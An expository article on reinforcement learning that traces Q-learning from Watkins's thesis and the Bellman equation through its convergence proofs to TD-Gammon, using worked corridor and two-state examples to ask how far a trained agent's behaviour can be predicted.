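# Q-learning and the deep Q-network, from Watkins to 2015, and what they show about predicting learned behaviour

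## Rewards, values and policies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning, one of its central methods, in his 1989 doctoral thesis. In Q-learning, the agent estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each situation, and corrects these estimates as it acts. In 2015 the company DeepMind published the deep Q-network, a version of Q-learning that computes the estimates with a neural network. It learned to play Atari video games from screen images.

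Designers choose a reward and a learning rule for such an agent rather than specifying its behaviour, which comes from training. How much one can predict about that behaviour in advance depends on what the reward, the estimates and the learning rule each determine. The field has precise terms for all three.

### A corridor with two exits

A corridor has three cells in a column, s1 at the top, then s2, then s3, with an exit beyond each end. The agent can step up or down. Leaving by the bottom exit gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. Either exit ends the run, which is called an episode. Murphy (2025) solves this corridor under several settings in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, and the example is small enough to check by hand.

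The agent's cell is the state, a step up or down is an action, and the number returned after each step is the reward. In the corridor, every action has one certain result, but in general an action leads to each possible next state with some probability. A Markov decision process is a problem of this form, with the assumption that the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, treat everything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. This includes the calculation of the reward, even when a robot's own hardware performs it, because the reward defines the task. They also state the reward hypothesis, the field's working assumption that maximising the expected sum of rewards can represent anything we mean by a goal. Murphy remarks that whether this is true depends on what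 one means by goals and purposes.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It can be a fixed choice, such as "always step down", or a set of probabilities, such as a coin toss. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor, gamma, between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With gamma at 0.9, an agent that walks straight down from s1 collects rewards of 0, 0 and then 1, so its return is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task never ends, and it favours quick routes over slow ones. Murphy also interprets a discount factor of gamma as an assumption that the interaction has a 1 − gamma chance of ending at each step.

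The state value, written V, is the return that the agent can expect from a state if it follows a given policy. The action value, written Q, is the expected return from taking a given action first and following the policy after that. Both depend on the policy. The cell s1 is worth 0.81 under "always step down" but only about 0.17 under the coin toss, because half the time the agent leaves at once by the wrong exit. Sutton and Barto give another example on a five-by-five grid, where an agent moves at random and loses 1 whenever it bumps into the edge. One cell gives a reward of 10 on every visit, but its value is only 8.8 because it sends the agent to the bottom row, where bumps are likely. Another cell gives a reward of 5 and has a value of 5.3, because it sends the agent to a cell with a positive value.

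### The Bellman equation and value iteration

Some policies do at least as well as every other policy from every state. These are the optimal policies. There may be several, but they all share the same values, which carry a star. Richard Bellman's work of the 1950s supplies the equation that these values satisfy:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

The left side of the equation is the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally from then on. R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward. The sum covers every possible next state *s′*, weighted by its probability, p(s′ | s, a). For each next state, the maximum is the value of the best action available there, and gamma discounts the sum by one step. An infinite sum of future rewards thus reduces to the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. The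 value of a state, V\*(s), is the largest Q\*(s, a) in that state.

In the corridor the equation has these solutions:

| State and action | gamma = 0 | gamma = 0.9 | gamma = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, up | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s1, down | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| s2, up | 0 | 0.73 | 1 |
| s2, down | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| s3, up | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| s3, down | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(Murphy's text gives 1 for every entry at gamma = 1, but in his own worked run a step up from s1 ends the episode with nothing, so that entry has to be 0.)

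An agent that always takes the action with the highest value is greedy. At gamma = 0.9 the greedy agent walks down from every cell. At gamma = 0 the values favour an action only in s3, because nothing beyond the next step counts. At gamma = 1, in the right-hand column, both actions in s2 are worth 1, because the agent can still reach the bottom exit after a step up. An agent that always broke this tie by going up would move back and forth between s1 and s2 forever and never collect the reward, even though every step was greedy. The discount factor is therefore part of the task's specification. Murphy says that choosing it is up to the designer, like choosing the reward.

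If the rules of the world are known, a computer can find these values by value iteration. It starts from any guess, say 0 everywhere, and replaces each state's value with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, using the current guess for the states that come next:

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_k(s') \Big]$$

After one sweep of the corridor at gamma = 0.9, s3 has the value 1 and the other cells still have 0. The second sweep gives s2 the value 0.9, and the third gives s1 the value 0.81, after which nothing changes. Nonzero values spread backwards from the exit, one cell per sweep. In any finite problem with gamma below 1, each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by gamma or less, so the procedure converges to the optimal values from any starting guess.

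### Learning without the rules

Value iteration needs the probability of every next state and the expected reward of every action. An agent in an unfamiliar world has neither, so it must estimate values from experience. Each sample of experience consists of a state, the action the agent took, the reward it received and the state that followed.

The simplest way is to finish the episode, add up the return, and average over many episodes. Researchers call this Monte Carlo estimation. It is sound but slow, since each return contains the luck of every step along the way. Temporal-difference learning makes its correction after a single step:

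$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big]$$

The bracket is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one. The learning rate, η, sets how much of that gap the agent closes. Suppose the agent values s3 at 1 and s2 at 0, and steps down from s2 to s3. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for s2 rises to 0.09 without the agent having to reach the exit. This is an example of bootstrapping, which means moving one estimate towards a target that contains another estimate. That second estimate may itself be wrong.

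To choose an action using state values, an agent must know where each action leads. With action values, an agent that does not know the rules only has to compare the values of its available actions, which is why Watkins's method learns Q and not V.

An agent that learns from samples also learns only about the actions it tries. Suppose the top exit of the corridor now gives a reward of 0.1, the agent starts in s1 with every estimate at 0, and its first step happens to be upwards. The estimate for stepping up is then positive and the estimate for stepping down is still 0, so a purely greedy agent will leave by the top exit in every later episode and never find the larger reward. To find it, the agent has to explore, which means sometimes taking an action that does not have the highest estimate.

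The usual remedy is the epsilon-greedy rule, under which the agent chooses at random among all the actions with a small probability epsilon and otherwise chooses the action with the highest estimate. For prediction, it matters that these probabilities depend on which estimate is higher and not on the size of the gap. In Murphy's example, with two actions and an epsilon of 0.1, the agent takes the higher-rated action 95 per cent of the time whether the estimates are 9 and 1 or 5.1 and 4.9. But if the weaker action's estimate rises from 4.9 to 5.05 and the other's falls from 5.1 to 4.95, the probability of choosing the formerly weaker action jumps from 5 to 95 per cent. Boltzmann exploration is smoother because it gives each action a probability that rises with its estimate. Under the setting Murphy uses, the same change moves the probability only from 45 to 53 per cent.

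A state's value depends on the policy the agent follows, and exploration changes that policy. In the original corridor, an epsilon-greedy agent with epsilon at 0.1 sometimes leaves by the top exit by accident, so s1 is worth about 0.75 under its policy, compared with 0.81 under the greedy policy. On-policy learning estimates the value of the policy the agent is following, including its random steps, while off-policy learning estimates the value of one policy from actions taken under another. Q-learning is off-policy, so it estimates the values of the greedy policy however much the agent explores. It can therefore learn from old records, earlier versions of itself or human demonstrations.

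So far each pair of state and action has had its own entry in a table. Backgammon has about 10^20 states, by Sutton and Barto's count, which is too many for a table, but a neural network can be used instead. The network is a function that turns a description of the state into estimates of value, using many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in successive layers. Gradient descent trains it by measuring the squared difference between its output and a target, calculating which way a small change in each weight would reduce that difference, and moving all the weights a little in those directions. Repeated over many examples, this brings the outputs closer to the targets, and the network also produces estimates for states it was not trained on. Because all states share the same weights, a correction can change the values of states the agent was not visiting, whereas a correction in a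 table changes only one entry.

### From Samuel to the deep Q-network

In 1959 Arthur Samuel published a checkers program whose learning method was, according to Sutton and Barto, the first to include temporal differences. Little followed for more than a decade. In 1988 Richard Sutton separated temporal-difference learning from the choice of actions, treated it as a general method of prediction, and proved that it converges in some cases. A year later, Watkins's thesis joined temporal-difference learning to Bellman's theory of optimal control. In 1992 Watkins and Peter Dayan published what Royal Holloway, Watkins's college, describes as the first rigorous proof that Q-learning converges.

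Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon, which he described in papers from 1992 to 1995, combined temporal differences with a neural network and drew wide attention to the field. But between 1995 and 1997, researchers published small examples in which value estimates grow without limit once shared parameters replace the table. Leemon Baird's 1995 example has only seven states. In 2005, neural fitted Q iteration applied neural networks to Q-learning by fitting the network afresh to a whole batch of stored experience at each round. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that people who worked on game-playing programs still widely thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate to be useful until 2013, when a simple one learned Atari games from the pixels. That network was the first version of the deep Q-network, which the 2015 *Nature* paper made famous.

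### Three grounds for a prediction

One way to predict what a trained agent will do in a state where nobody has observed it is to assume that it acts optimally for its reward. The predictor writes down the reward, the discount factor and the rules of the environment, solves the Bellman equation, and expects the agent to take the action with the highest value in the solution. This requires knowledge of the task but no access to the agent.

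A predictor who can inspect the agent's internals may instead read its value estimates. If the entry for stepping down from s2 is 0.9 and the entry for stepping up is 0.73, a greedy agent will step down, whether or not those numbers are correct. The estimates are also meant to predict how much reward will follow, and that prediction can fail independently of the one about the agent's action.

The remaining basis for prediction is the agent's past behaviour. An observer notes what the agent has done in many states and expects it to act the same way in states that look similar. The observer does not need to know the reward or the agent's value estimates, but does need some way to judge which states are similar.

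Once the agent has fully learned a corridor, we get the same prediction whether we assume optimal behaviour, read the value estimates or consult a record of past actions. Before that, the predictions can differ. Two episodes into the learning run that Murphy tabulates, the estimates for s2 and s3 are already higher for stepping down, while both estimates for s1 are still 0. Assuming optimality, we would predict a step down from s1. The tied estimates give no prediction there, but a record would show that the agent has stepped down from s1 every time.

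Safety work needs such predictions before deployment because developers must decide whether to deploy an agent before they have most of the evidence about its behaviour. Tests cover a small part of the states that the agent will meet, and some mistakes cause harm the first time they happen. The reward may also be at fault. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. The programmer can then correct the reward and train the program again, with little harm done. Sutton and Barto also describe an agent that sets the temperature and stirring rate of a vat of bacteria. A similar mistake in that agent's reward could ruin the batch before anyone noticed. If the agent controlled a power grid or a weapon instead, the operators might have no chance to train it again.

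## The Q-learning update and its convergence guarantee

Q-learning is a method for choosing actions, but its update comes from earlier work on the simpler problem of predicting the outcome of a process before it ends. Sutton's *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988) illustrates this with a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecaster puts the chance at 50 per cent on Monday and 75 per cent on Tuesday, then on Tuesday temporal-difference learning raises the predictions made on days like Monday, without waiting for Saturday's weather.

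### TD(0) and TD(lambda)

The simplest temporal-difference method, TD(0), is the one-step update from the corridor. Write δ for the temporal-difference error. TD(0) adds η times δ to the estimate for the state that the agent has just left, and changes nothing else. TD(lambda) uses the same error to correct the states before that one as well, by an amount that shrinks with their distance in the past:

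$$V(s_{t-k}) \leftarrow V(s_{t-k}) + \eta\,(\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta_t \qquad k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

Lambda is a number between 0 and 1. At 0, only the latest state's estimate changes, which gives TD(0). At 1, if the estimates stay fixed until the episode ends, a state's corrections over the episode add up to η times the gap between the actual return and the old estimate. This is the Monte Carlo method, which does not use the estimates of other states.

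Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, explain the tradeoff at intermediate values of lambda in TD(lambda). A target can combine the next n actual rewards with the current estimate for the state reached after them. Error in that estimate carries over into the target when n is small, while a large n adds random variation from many steps. TD(lambda) averages the targets for every n, with weights proportional to powers of lambda, so a higher lambda reduces the error from the estimates but increases the noise.

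A guess can be a better target than the real outcome. Sutton illustrates this with a board game in which a player knows from long experience that a certain position loses 90 per cent of the time. The player reaches an unfamiliar position, moves from there into the bad one, and wins anyway. A method that learns only from outcomes would rate the unfamiliar position as a winning one. TD(0) would give it about the same low value as the position it led to. This is the better estimate, because the win after that point was luck.

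Sutton tested this on a random walk along a row of five squares with an exit at each end. Each walk starts in the middle square and moves left or right with equal probability until it leaves. A walk counts as 1 if it leaves on the right and 0 if it leaves on the left, so the value of a square is the probability of leaving on the right from there. The true values are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6, from left to right. Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each, ran seven settings of lambda on all of them, and measured how far the final estimates were from the true values.

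In the first experiment, Sutton presented each set of ten walks repeatedly until the estimates stopped changing. The error was lowest with lambda at 0 and highest with lambda at 1. With lambda at 1, the method finds the estimates that best fit the outcomes of those ten walks, but these may not be the best predictions for new walks. Sutton proved that under this repeated training, TD(0), the method with lambda at 0, arrives at the values that would be correct if each move's true probability equaled its frequency in the ten walks. TD(0) therefore uses information about which squares lead to which, while the method with lambda at 1 ignores it.

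In the second experiment, the methods processed each training set only once. Lambda at 1 again performed worst, but the best setting was now near 0.3. TD(0) is slow to pass information backwards. If every estimate starts at 0.5 and the first walk goes straight to the right-hand exit, TD(0) raises only the estimate for the last square before the exit. With lambda at 0.3, the estimate for the square before that also rises by 30 per cent of that correction, and the estimate for the middle square by 9 per cent.

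Sutton also proved that the average predictions of TD(0) converge to the true values in tasks of this kind if the learning rate is small enough. According to his paper, nobody had previously proved that any temporal-difference method was stable. His result covers only prediction, since a random walk involves no choice of actions.

### From prediction to control

Watkins met Sutton at a workshop in California in 1987, and on the flight home he read a paper by Sutton, Barto and Anderson about learning to balance a pole. As he recalls in Royal Holloway's *Turing Award 2025*, he looked for a theory that would explain why their algorithm worked, and found it in a book of 1962 on dynamic programming, the family of methods to which value iteration belongs. The book assumed that whoever did the calculation knew the whole problem. Watkins wondered whether a small animal living inside the problem,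 and seeing one state at a time, could learn an optimal policy. His thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), argues that animals are unlikely to carry out the standard calculations, and looks for methods that need neither a model of the environment nor a long memory. The simplest he found was one-step Q-learning:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\Big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\Big]$$

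The agent takes action *a* in state *s*, receives the reward *r*, and moves to state *s′*. It takes the highest estimate available in *s′*, discounts it, and adds the reward. It then moves the entry for (*s*, *a*) part of the way towards this sum and leaves every other entry unchanged.

The bracket contains the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, with one observed reward in place of the expected reward and one observed next state in place of the sum over all possible next states. Jaakkola and colleagues point out that this substitution works because the maximum in the equation for action values is inside the sum, so a single sample is right on average, given the current estimates. In the equation for state values, the maximum is outside the sum. An agent would have to average over the outcomes of every action before taking the maximum, but one step gives it a sample for only one action.

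The maximum also makes the method off-policy. The reward and the next state depend on the state and the action tried, and it makes no difference whether the agent tried the action because it looked best or because a random number told it to. From the next state onwards, the target assumes the action with the highest estimate, whatever the agent really does there. The policy that produced the experience therefore does not appear anywhere in the update. (When the estimates are noisy, the maximum also tends to pick out those that are too high by chance.)

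### Two states, worked by hand

For example, a task might have two states, A and B. In A the agent can stop, which gives a reward of 0.3 and ends the episode, or go on to B, which gives no reward. In B it can only go on, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The learning rate is 0.5 and gamma is 0.9. The agent has already learned that the value of stopping is 0.3, and both of its estimates for going on start at 0.

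In the first episode in which the agent goes on, the target at A is 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, so the estimate for going on stays at 0. At B the target is 1, and the estimate moves halfway there, to 0.5. In the next such episode, the target at A is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the estimate for going on moves halfway there, to 0.225. The table continues the calculation and includes only the episodes in which the agent goes on.

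| Episode | Target at A | Going on at A | Going on at B | Greedy action at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | stop |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.75 | stop |
| 3 | 0.675 | 0.45 | 0.875 | go on |
| 4 | 0.788 | 0.619 | 0.938 | go on |
| Limit | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | go on |

The greedy action at A changes to "go on" in the third episode, when the estimate for that action rises to 0.45 and passes the other action's 0.3. The estimate is still only half of its limit, so it would be a poor forecast of the reward to come, but it is already high enough to rank the two actions correctly. Because the ranking is wrong for the first two episodes, anyone who assumed that the agent was optimal would have predicted "go on" too early. Reading the estimates would have predicted the greedy choice correctly throughout.

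A record of past behaviour is a worse predictor here than the table suggests. A greedy agent that rates stopping at 0.3 and going on at 0 will never go on, so the three episodes of going on have to come from exploration. With epsilon at 0.1, the agent goes on in 5 per cent of episodes, so it needs 60 episodes on average to collect three, and it stops in about 57 of them. After that it goes on 95 per cent of the time, although the task has not changed. When the agent switches also depends on how close the two actions are in value. If the reward for stopping were 0.85, going on would still be the better choice, but its estimate would not exceed the estimate for stopping until the eighth episode of going on.

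The effect of learning off-policy appears if the agent has a second action in B, which ends the episode with no reward, and chooses between the two actions there by coin toss. Going on from A then leads to the reward of 1 only half the time, so its value under the agent's actual policy is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Q-learning still converges to 0.9, the value of going on and then always taking the action that earns 1. Sarsa, a related on-policy method, uses the value of the action actually taken next instead of the maximum, and would converge to 0.45.

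### The theorem of Watkins and Dayan

The two-state example converges because it is small and nothing in it is random. Watkins had sketched a general proof in his thesis, but Peter Dayan, then a graduate student in Edinburgh, wrote to him that the sketch did not establish convergence with probability 1. The two of them repaired it together. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, prove that every estimate Q(s, a) converges to the optimal value Q\*(s, a) with probability 1 under these conditions:

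- The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, and gamma is below 1.
- The agent stores a separate estimate for every state and action in a table.
- No reward is larger in size than some fixed bound.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The learning rates lie between 0 and 1, and for each pair of state and action, counting only the occasions on which the agent tries that pair, they satisfy

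$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \eta_i = \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \eta_i^2 < \infty$$

Learning rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on for successive tries meet both requirements. The first sum must be infinite so that the agent can correct a starting error of any size. If the rates were 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, an estimate with a fixed target would always keep at least half of its starting error.

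The second sum must be finite so that the noise dies away. Suppose going on at B gives a reward of 2 or 0 with equal probability, instead of always 1. With the rate fixed at 0.5, the estimate at B is at least 1 after every reward of 2 and at most 1 after every reward of 0, so it never settles. A long enough run of zeros also pulls the estimate for going on at A below 0.3. Because such runs keep occurring, the greedy action at A keeps changing back to "stop", however long the agent has trained. With shrinking rates, each new reward changes the estimates less, and they settle on the averages.

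Watkins and Dayan say the most important condition is that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. They concede that this is a strong condition, but add that no method could guarantee an optimal policy in a random environment with a weaker one. The order of the tries does not matter, and consecutive steps need not follow on from one another, so the agent can learn from old records in shuffled order. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) restates the point in modern terms. How the agent visits states and selects actions is irrelevant as long as the samples cover every state-action pair well enough.

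The convergence guarantee also depends on storing the values in a table. Watkins had already shown in his thesis that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly when the values are stored in other ways. The neural networks used in later years do not store the values in a table.

The theorem extends to undiscounted tasks if the agent will eventually reach a final state whatever it does. The corridor with two exits does not qualify, because an agent can go back and forth forever. Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, later proved convergence for some undiscounted tasks in which some policies may never reach a final state.

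### A proof with a deck of cards

Watkins and Dayan's proof uses an imaginary card game called the action-replay process. Each card records the state, action, reward, next state and learning rate for one step of the agent's experience. The cards are stacked in order, with the latest on top, and the bottom card holds the starting estimates.

A player of this game starts in some state, chooses an action, and discards cards from the top of the pile until one shows the same state and action. The player then flips a biased coin whose probability of heads is the card's learning rate. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state written there, and continues with only the cards underneath. On tails, the player discards that card too and keeps searching. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the starting estimate, and the game ends.

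The first half of the proof shows that the best possible play in this game is worth exactly what Q-learning has in its table. The two-state example makes this easy to check. After three episodes of going on, the pile holds six cards, alternately from A and from B, and every coin is fair. A player who goes on from A uses the newest A card half the time. That leads to B with two B cards left, where the chance of collecting the 1 is three quarters. A quarter of the time the player uses the second A card, which leaves one B card and an even chance of the 1. The oldest A card leaves no B cards and therefore brings nothing. The value is

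$$0.9 \times \big(\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{2}\big) = 0.45,$$

the same as the entry in the table after the third episode. The general proof adds one card at a time and shows that the Q-learning update changes the table in just the way that the new card changes the value of the game.

The second half of the proof shows that the card game becomes increasingly like the real task as the pile grows. Drawing a card for a given state and action is a weighted random choice among the recorded outcomes of taking that action in that state. Under the two conditions on the learning rates, the weighted averages of these outcomes approach the true expected rewards and the true probabilities of each next state. This does not hold low in the pile, where there are too few cards. But discounting makes everything beyond a certain number of steps negligible, and a player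 who starts high enough is very unlikely to sink that low within those steps. The game's optimal values therefore approach the task's optimal values. The first half showed that the values in the table are the game's optimal values, so the table also approaches the optimal values of the task.

### A proof by shrinking errors

The card game is specific to Q-learning, and Jaakkola and colleagues objected that it hides the connection with stochastic approximation, the general theory of noisy averaging. Their proof starts from value iteration, where each sweep multiplies the largest error by gamma or less. A mapping that shrinks distances in this way is called a contraction.

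Write Δ(s, a) for the error in an entry, the difference between Q(s, a) and Q\*(s, a). Subtracting Q\*(s, a) from both sides of the Q-learning update gives

$$\Delta(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,\Delta(s,a) + \eta\,F, \qquad F = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q^*(s,a)$$

If the estimates for the next state were all correct, F would average 0, because Q\* solves the Bellman equation. If they are wrong, the average of F is at most gamma times the largest error anywhere in the table. Each update therefore pulls an entry's error towards a number that is smaller on average than the largest error. The rest of F is random variation that averages to zero. Jaakkola and colleagues show that this variation has a limited spread and that the shrinking learning rates remove its effect in the long run.

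Tsitsiklis independently reached the same conclusion by the following argument. Suppose that from some time on, no error in the table exceeds a bound D. Apart from noise, the targets are then within gamma times D of the true values. After enough further updates, the noise averages out and every error is within a bound slightly smaller than D. If gamma is 0.9, the new bound could be 0.95 D. Repeating the argument from there gives 0.9025 D, and so on towards zero. Every entry needs enough updates before the bound can drop even once, so a single neglected action can delay convergence for the whole table. The argument also assumes that each update leaves the other entries unchanged, which is no longer true when entries share parameters.

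These proofs relax some of the conditions of the 1992 proof. Tsitsiklis allows unbounded rewards as long as their variance is finite, lets the choice of what to try next depend on past experience, and permits updates that use outdated estimates, as when several processors work on the table at once. Jaakkola and colleagues also prove that TD(lambda) converges with probability 1, whereas Sutton's 1988 theorem showed convergence only on average.

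### The speed of convergence

None of these theorems puts a date on convergence. Szepesvari, in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, supplies a bound under stricter assumptions. The learner draws pairs of state and action independently from a fixed distribution, and the learning rate for each pair is one divided by the number of tries, counting the present one. Let R be the probability of the least frequent pair divided by that of the most frequent. For large t, the error after t steps is then at most a constant times

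$$\frac{1}{t^{\,R(1-\gamma)}}$$

if R(1 − gamma) is below one half. Otherwise the bound shrinks almost as fast as one over the square root of t, which is the usual speed for an average of random samples.

The exponent can be very small. If all state-action pairs are equally frequent and gamma is 0.9, the exponent is 0.1, and halving the bound takes 2^10, or about a thousand, times as much experience. If the rarest pair occurs a tenth as often as the most common one, the exponent falls to 0.01, and halving the bound takes 2^100 times as much. This is an upper bound, so learning could be faster in a given task, but Szepesvari thought that a slightly more complicated definition of R would make the bound exact.

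A task with one state and one action shows why convergence can be slow. Every step gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the same state, so with gamma at 0.9 the true value is 10. Starting from 0, with learning rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the estimate is about 5.3 after a thousand steps and about 7.6 after a million. The early targets were based on estimates that were far too low, and the later steps are too small to correct the error quickly. A fixed rate of 0.5 would bring the estimate to within 0.06 of the true value in a hundred steps, but if the rewards were random, the estimate would keep fluctuating with the noise. The designer therefore has to weigh guaranteed convergence in the long run against faster early learning.

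Exploration affects the speed of convergence through R. If an agent explores less and less until it takes only the best actions, the frequency of the other pairs falls to zero and the conditions for Szepesvari's bound no longer hold, though he expected that the same rates could be proved for that case. He also observed that an agent converges faster if it estimates the probabilities and rewards by simple averages and solves the resulting model, but this takes more computation. Watkins and Dayan describe an intermediate method, in which the agent remembers its steps and learns from each several times. This brings Q-learning closer to solving a model, but it also ties the estimates to the particular sample the agent collected. Regehr and Ayoub credit Even-Dar and colleagues with more precise rates in 2003.

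### What the theorem predicts about behaviour

When the theorem's conditions hold, the table an agent converges to depends only on the rewards, the discount factor and the rules of the environment. Two agents with different starting estimates, luck and exploration habits therefore converge to the same table. If the best action in a state beats the next best by a margin d, the greedy choice there is correct once every error is below d/2. A finite table has a smallest such margin, so with probability 1 there comes a time after which the greedy choice is optimal in every state. From then on, anyone who assumes optimality will predict the greedy choice correctly, at least where one action is strictly best. However, the theorem does not provide a way to tell from watching the agent whether that time has come.

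Even after the Q-values converge, the agent may not act greedily. The theorem requires it to keep trying every action, and an agent that does this with epsilon fixed at 0.1 will take a random action in a tenth of its steps for as long as it runs. The theorem is about the table of Q-values, which determines what the agent would do if someone switched exploration off.

Before convergence, an agent can behave in ways that neither the reward nor the finished policy would suggest. Watkins illustrates this in his teaching with pictures of a half-trained agent, which also accompany his recollections on the Royal Holloway page. The agent moves on a 500 by 500 grid with a small target and a bar-shaped puddle where rewards are negative. Epsilon is 0.1 and the starting estimates are below the true values. Value spreads backwards from the target slowly and in irregular fingers, because random exploration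 extends some routes before others. The agent then keeps using those routes even though better ones exist, a pattern Watkins calls path habits. Starting with estimates that are too high would remove the habits, but the agent would then explore far too much for any larger task. Watkins considers reinforcement learning only half an algorithm, with the control of exploration as the other half.

The theorem also doesn't determine which action an agent will prefer when two are tied. The optimal values are unique, but as Jaakkola and colleagues note, the optimal policy need not be. Suppose that stopping at A gave a reward of exactly 0.9, equal to the optimal value of going on. An agent whose estimates for going on start at 0 approaches 0.9 from below, so it always rates stopping higher. If those estimates start at 2, the agent approaches 0.9 from above and always rates going on higher. Both agents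 satisfy the theorem and are optimal, but they make opposite greedy choices for as long as they train, so predicting an agent's choice requires knowing its initial estimates. When rewards are random, the order of the two estimates can also keep switching as they converge to the same value.

The convergence theorem gives no guarantee for a state that the agent never visits. The state's table entries keep their starting values, and if those are all 0, the greedy action depends on how the program breaks ties. The agent's past behaviour in other states does not help predict this action, because the table does not record which states are similar. Two cells of a grid may look alike to an observer, but what the agent learns in one does not change the entries for the other until it moves between them, directly or through other states. This matters for any agent whose training covers only part of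 what it will meet later.

The theorem also needs the Markov assumption, that the past matters only through the present state. Sutton's board game shows how TD(0) can misjudge a position when this assumption fails. Suppose the bad position usually loses, but always wins when the player arrives from the unfamiliar one. TD(0) would then give the unfamiliar position a low value because it leads to the bad one, even though it is a sure win. Sutton thought that information about the order of states would help more often than it misled. Royal Holloway remarks on its Q-learning page that the field has built on the Markov assumption ever since Watkins's thesis and has perhaps not examined it enough.

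Finally, the theorem concerns the reward the agent receives. If the reward of 1 at B came from a faulty sensor, and the designers wanted the agent to stop at A, both proofs would still hold. The estimate for going on would still converge to 0.9, and more training would make the unwanted choice more reliable.

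## TD-Gammon, a neural network trained by self-play

Backgammon has far too many positions for a table of values, so the convergence theorems for tables do not cover a program that learns to play it. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, developed TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. It came close to the level of the best human players. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) explains that he wanted to find out what temporal-difference learning could do with a network of several layers. TD-Gammon learns the values of positions with TD(lambda), which passes each correction back to earlier states, rather than with Q-learning.

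### The game and its encoding

Each player has 15 checkers, and the two sides move in opposite directions along 24 spaces, with dice determining how far. The first player to move all their checkers home and off the board wins. If a checker is alone on a space, the opponent can hit it by landing there, which sends it back to the start. Two or more checkers of one colour on a space block the opponent from landing there. A win is called a gammon and counts double if the loser has not taken any checkers off. During the game, either player may offer to double the stakes, and the opponent must accept or give up the current stake.

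Backgammon has 21 different dice rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, so each further step of lookahead multiplies the number of positions by several hundred, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. This made deep search impractical, so a program had to judge positions mostly from the arrangement of the checkers. Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, learned to do this from recorded games between experts. It also received hand-made features, numbers that encode expert concepts such as the probability that the opponent will hit a lone checker. Neurogammon won the backgammon championship at the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

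The first version of TD-Gammon used neither expert games nor these features. Sutton and Barto describe its inputs in *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter of their textbook. Each space has four inputs for White's checkers and four for Black's. The first is 1 for a lone checker, the second is 1 for two or more, and the third is 1 for exactly three. If there are more than three, the fourth is half the number above three. Five white checkers on a space therefore set the second and fourth inputs to 1. This takes 192 inputs. Six more give the number of checkers waiting to re-enter after a hit, the number already off the board, and whose turn it is. Tesauro calls his experiments with these inputs knowledge-free, although an input that marks a lone checker points the network to the checkers in danger.

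### From a position to a move

The 198 inputs feed a layer of hidden units. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds up the results and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Four output units do the same with the numbers from the hidden units, and their outputs estimate the probabilities of an ordinary win and of a gammon for each side.

Together the four outputs give the expected score, which players call equity. Suppose they are 0.50 for an ordinary win by White, 0.15 for a white gammon, 0.27 for an ordinary win by Black and 0.08 for a black gammon. White's equity is then 0.50 + 2 × 0.15 − 0.27 − 2 × 0.08 = 0.37 points.

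After each roll, TD-Gammon runs its network on the position that each legal move would produce and plays the move with the highest equity for the side to move. The rules of backgammon determine exactly which position a move leads to, so the program can choose between actions without storing a value for each one. Its learning target also differs from Q-learning's because it contains no maximum over the next actions. TD-Gammon instead compares its estimates for successive positions in the game it is playing, which makes it an on-policy method.

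### Learning from its own games

After every move, the program changes all the weights of the network, written *w*, by this rule:

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \eta\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Here Y_t is an output of the network for the position at step t. The bracket is the temporal-difference error. It has no reward term because no reward arrives during the game, and no discount factor because gamma is 1. The gradient ∇_w Y_k gives, for each weight, how fast the output for position k would rise if that weight rose.

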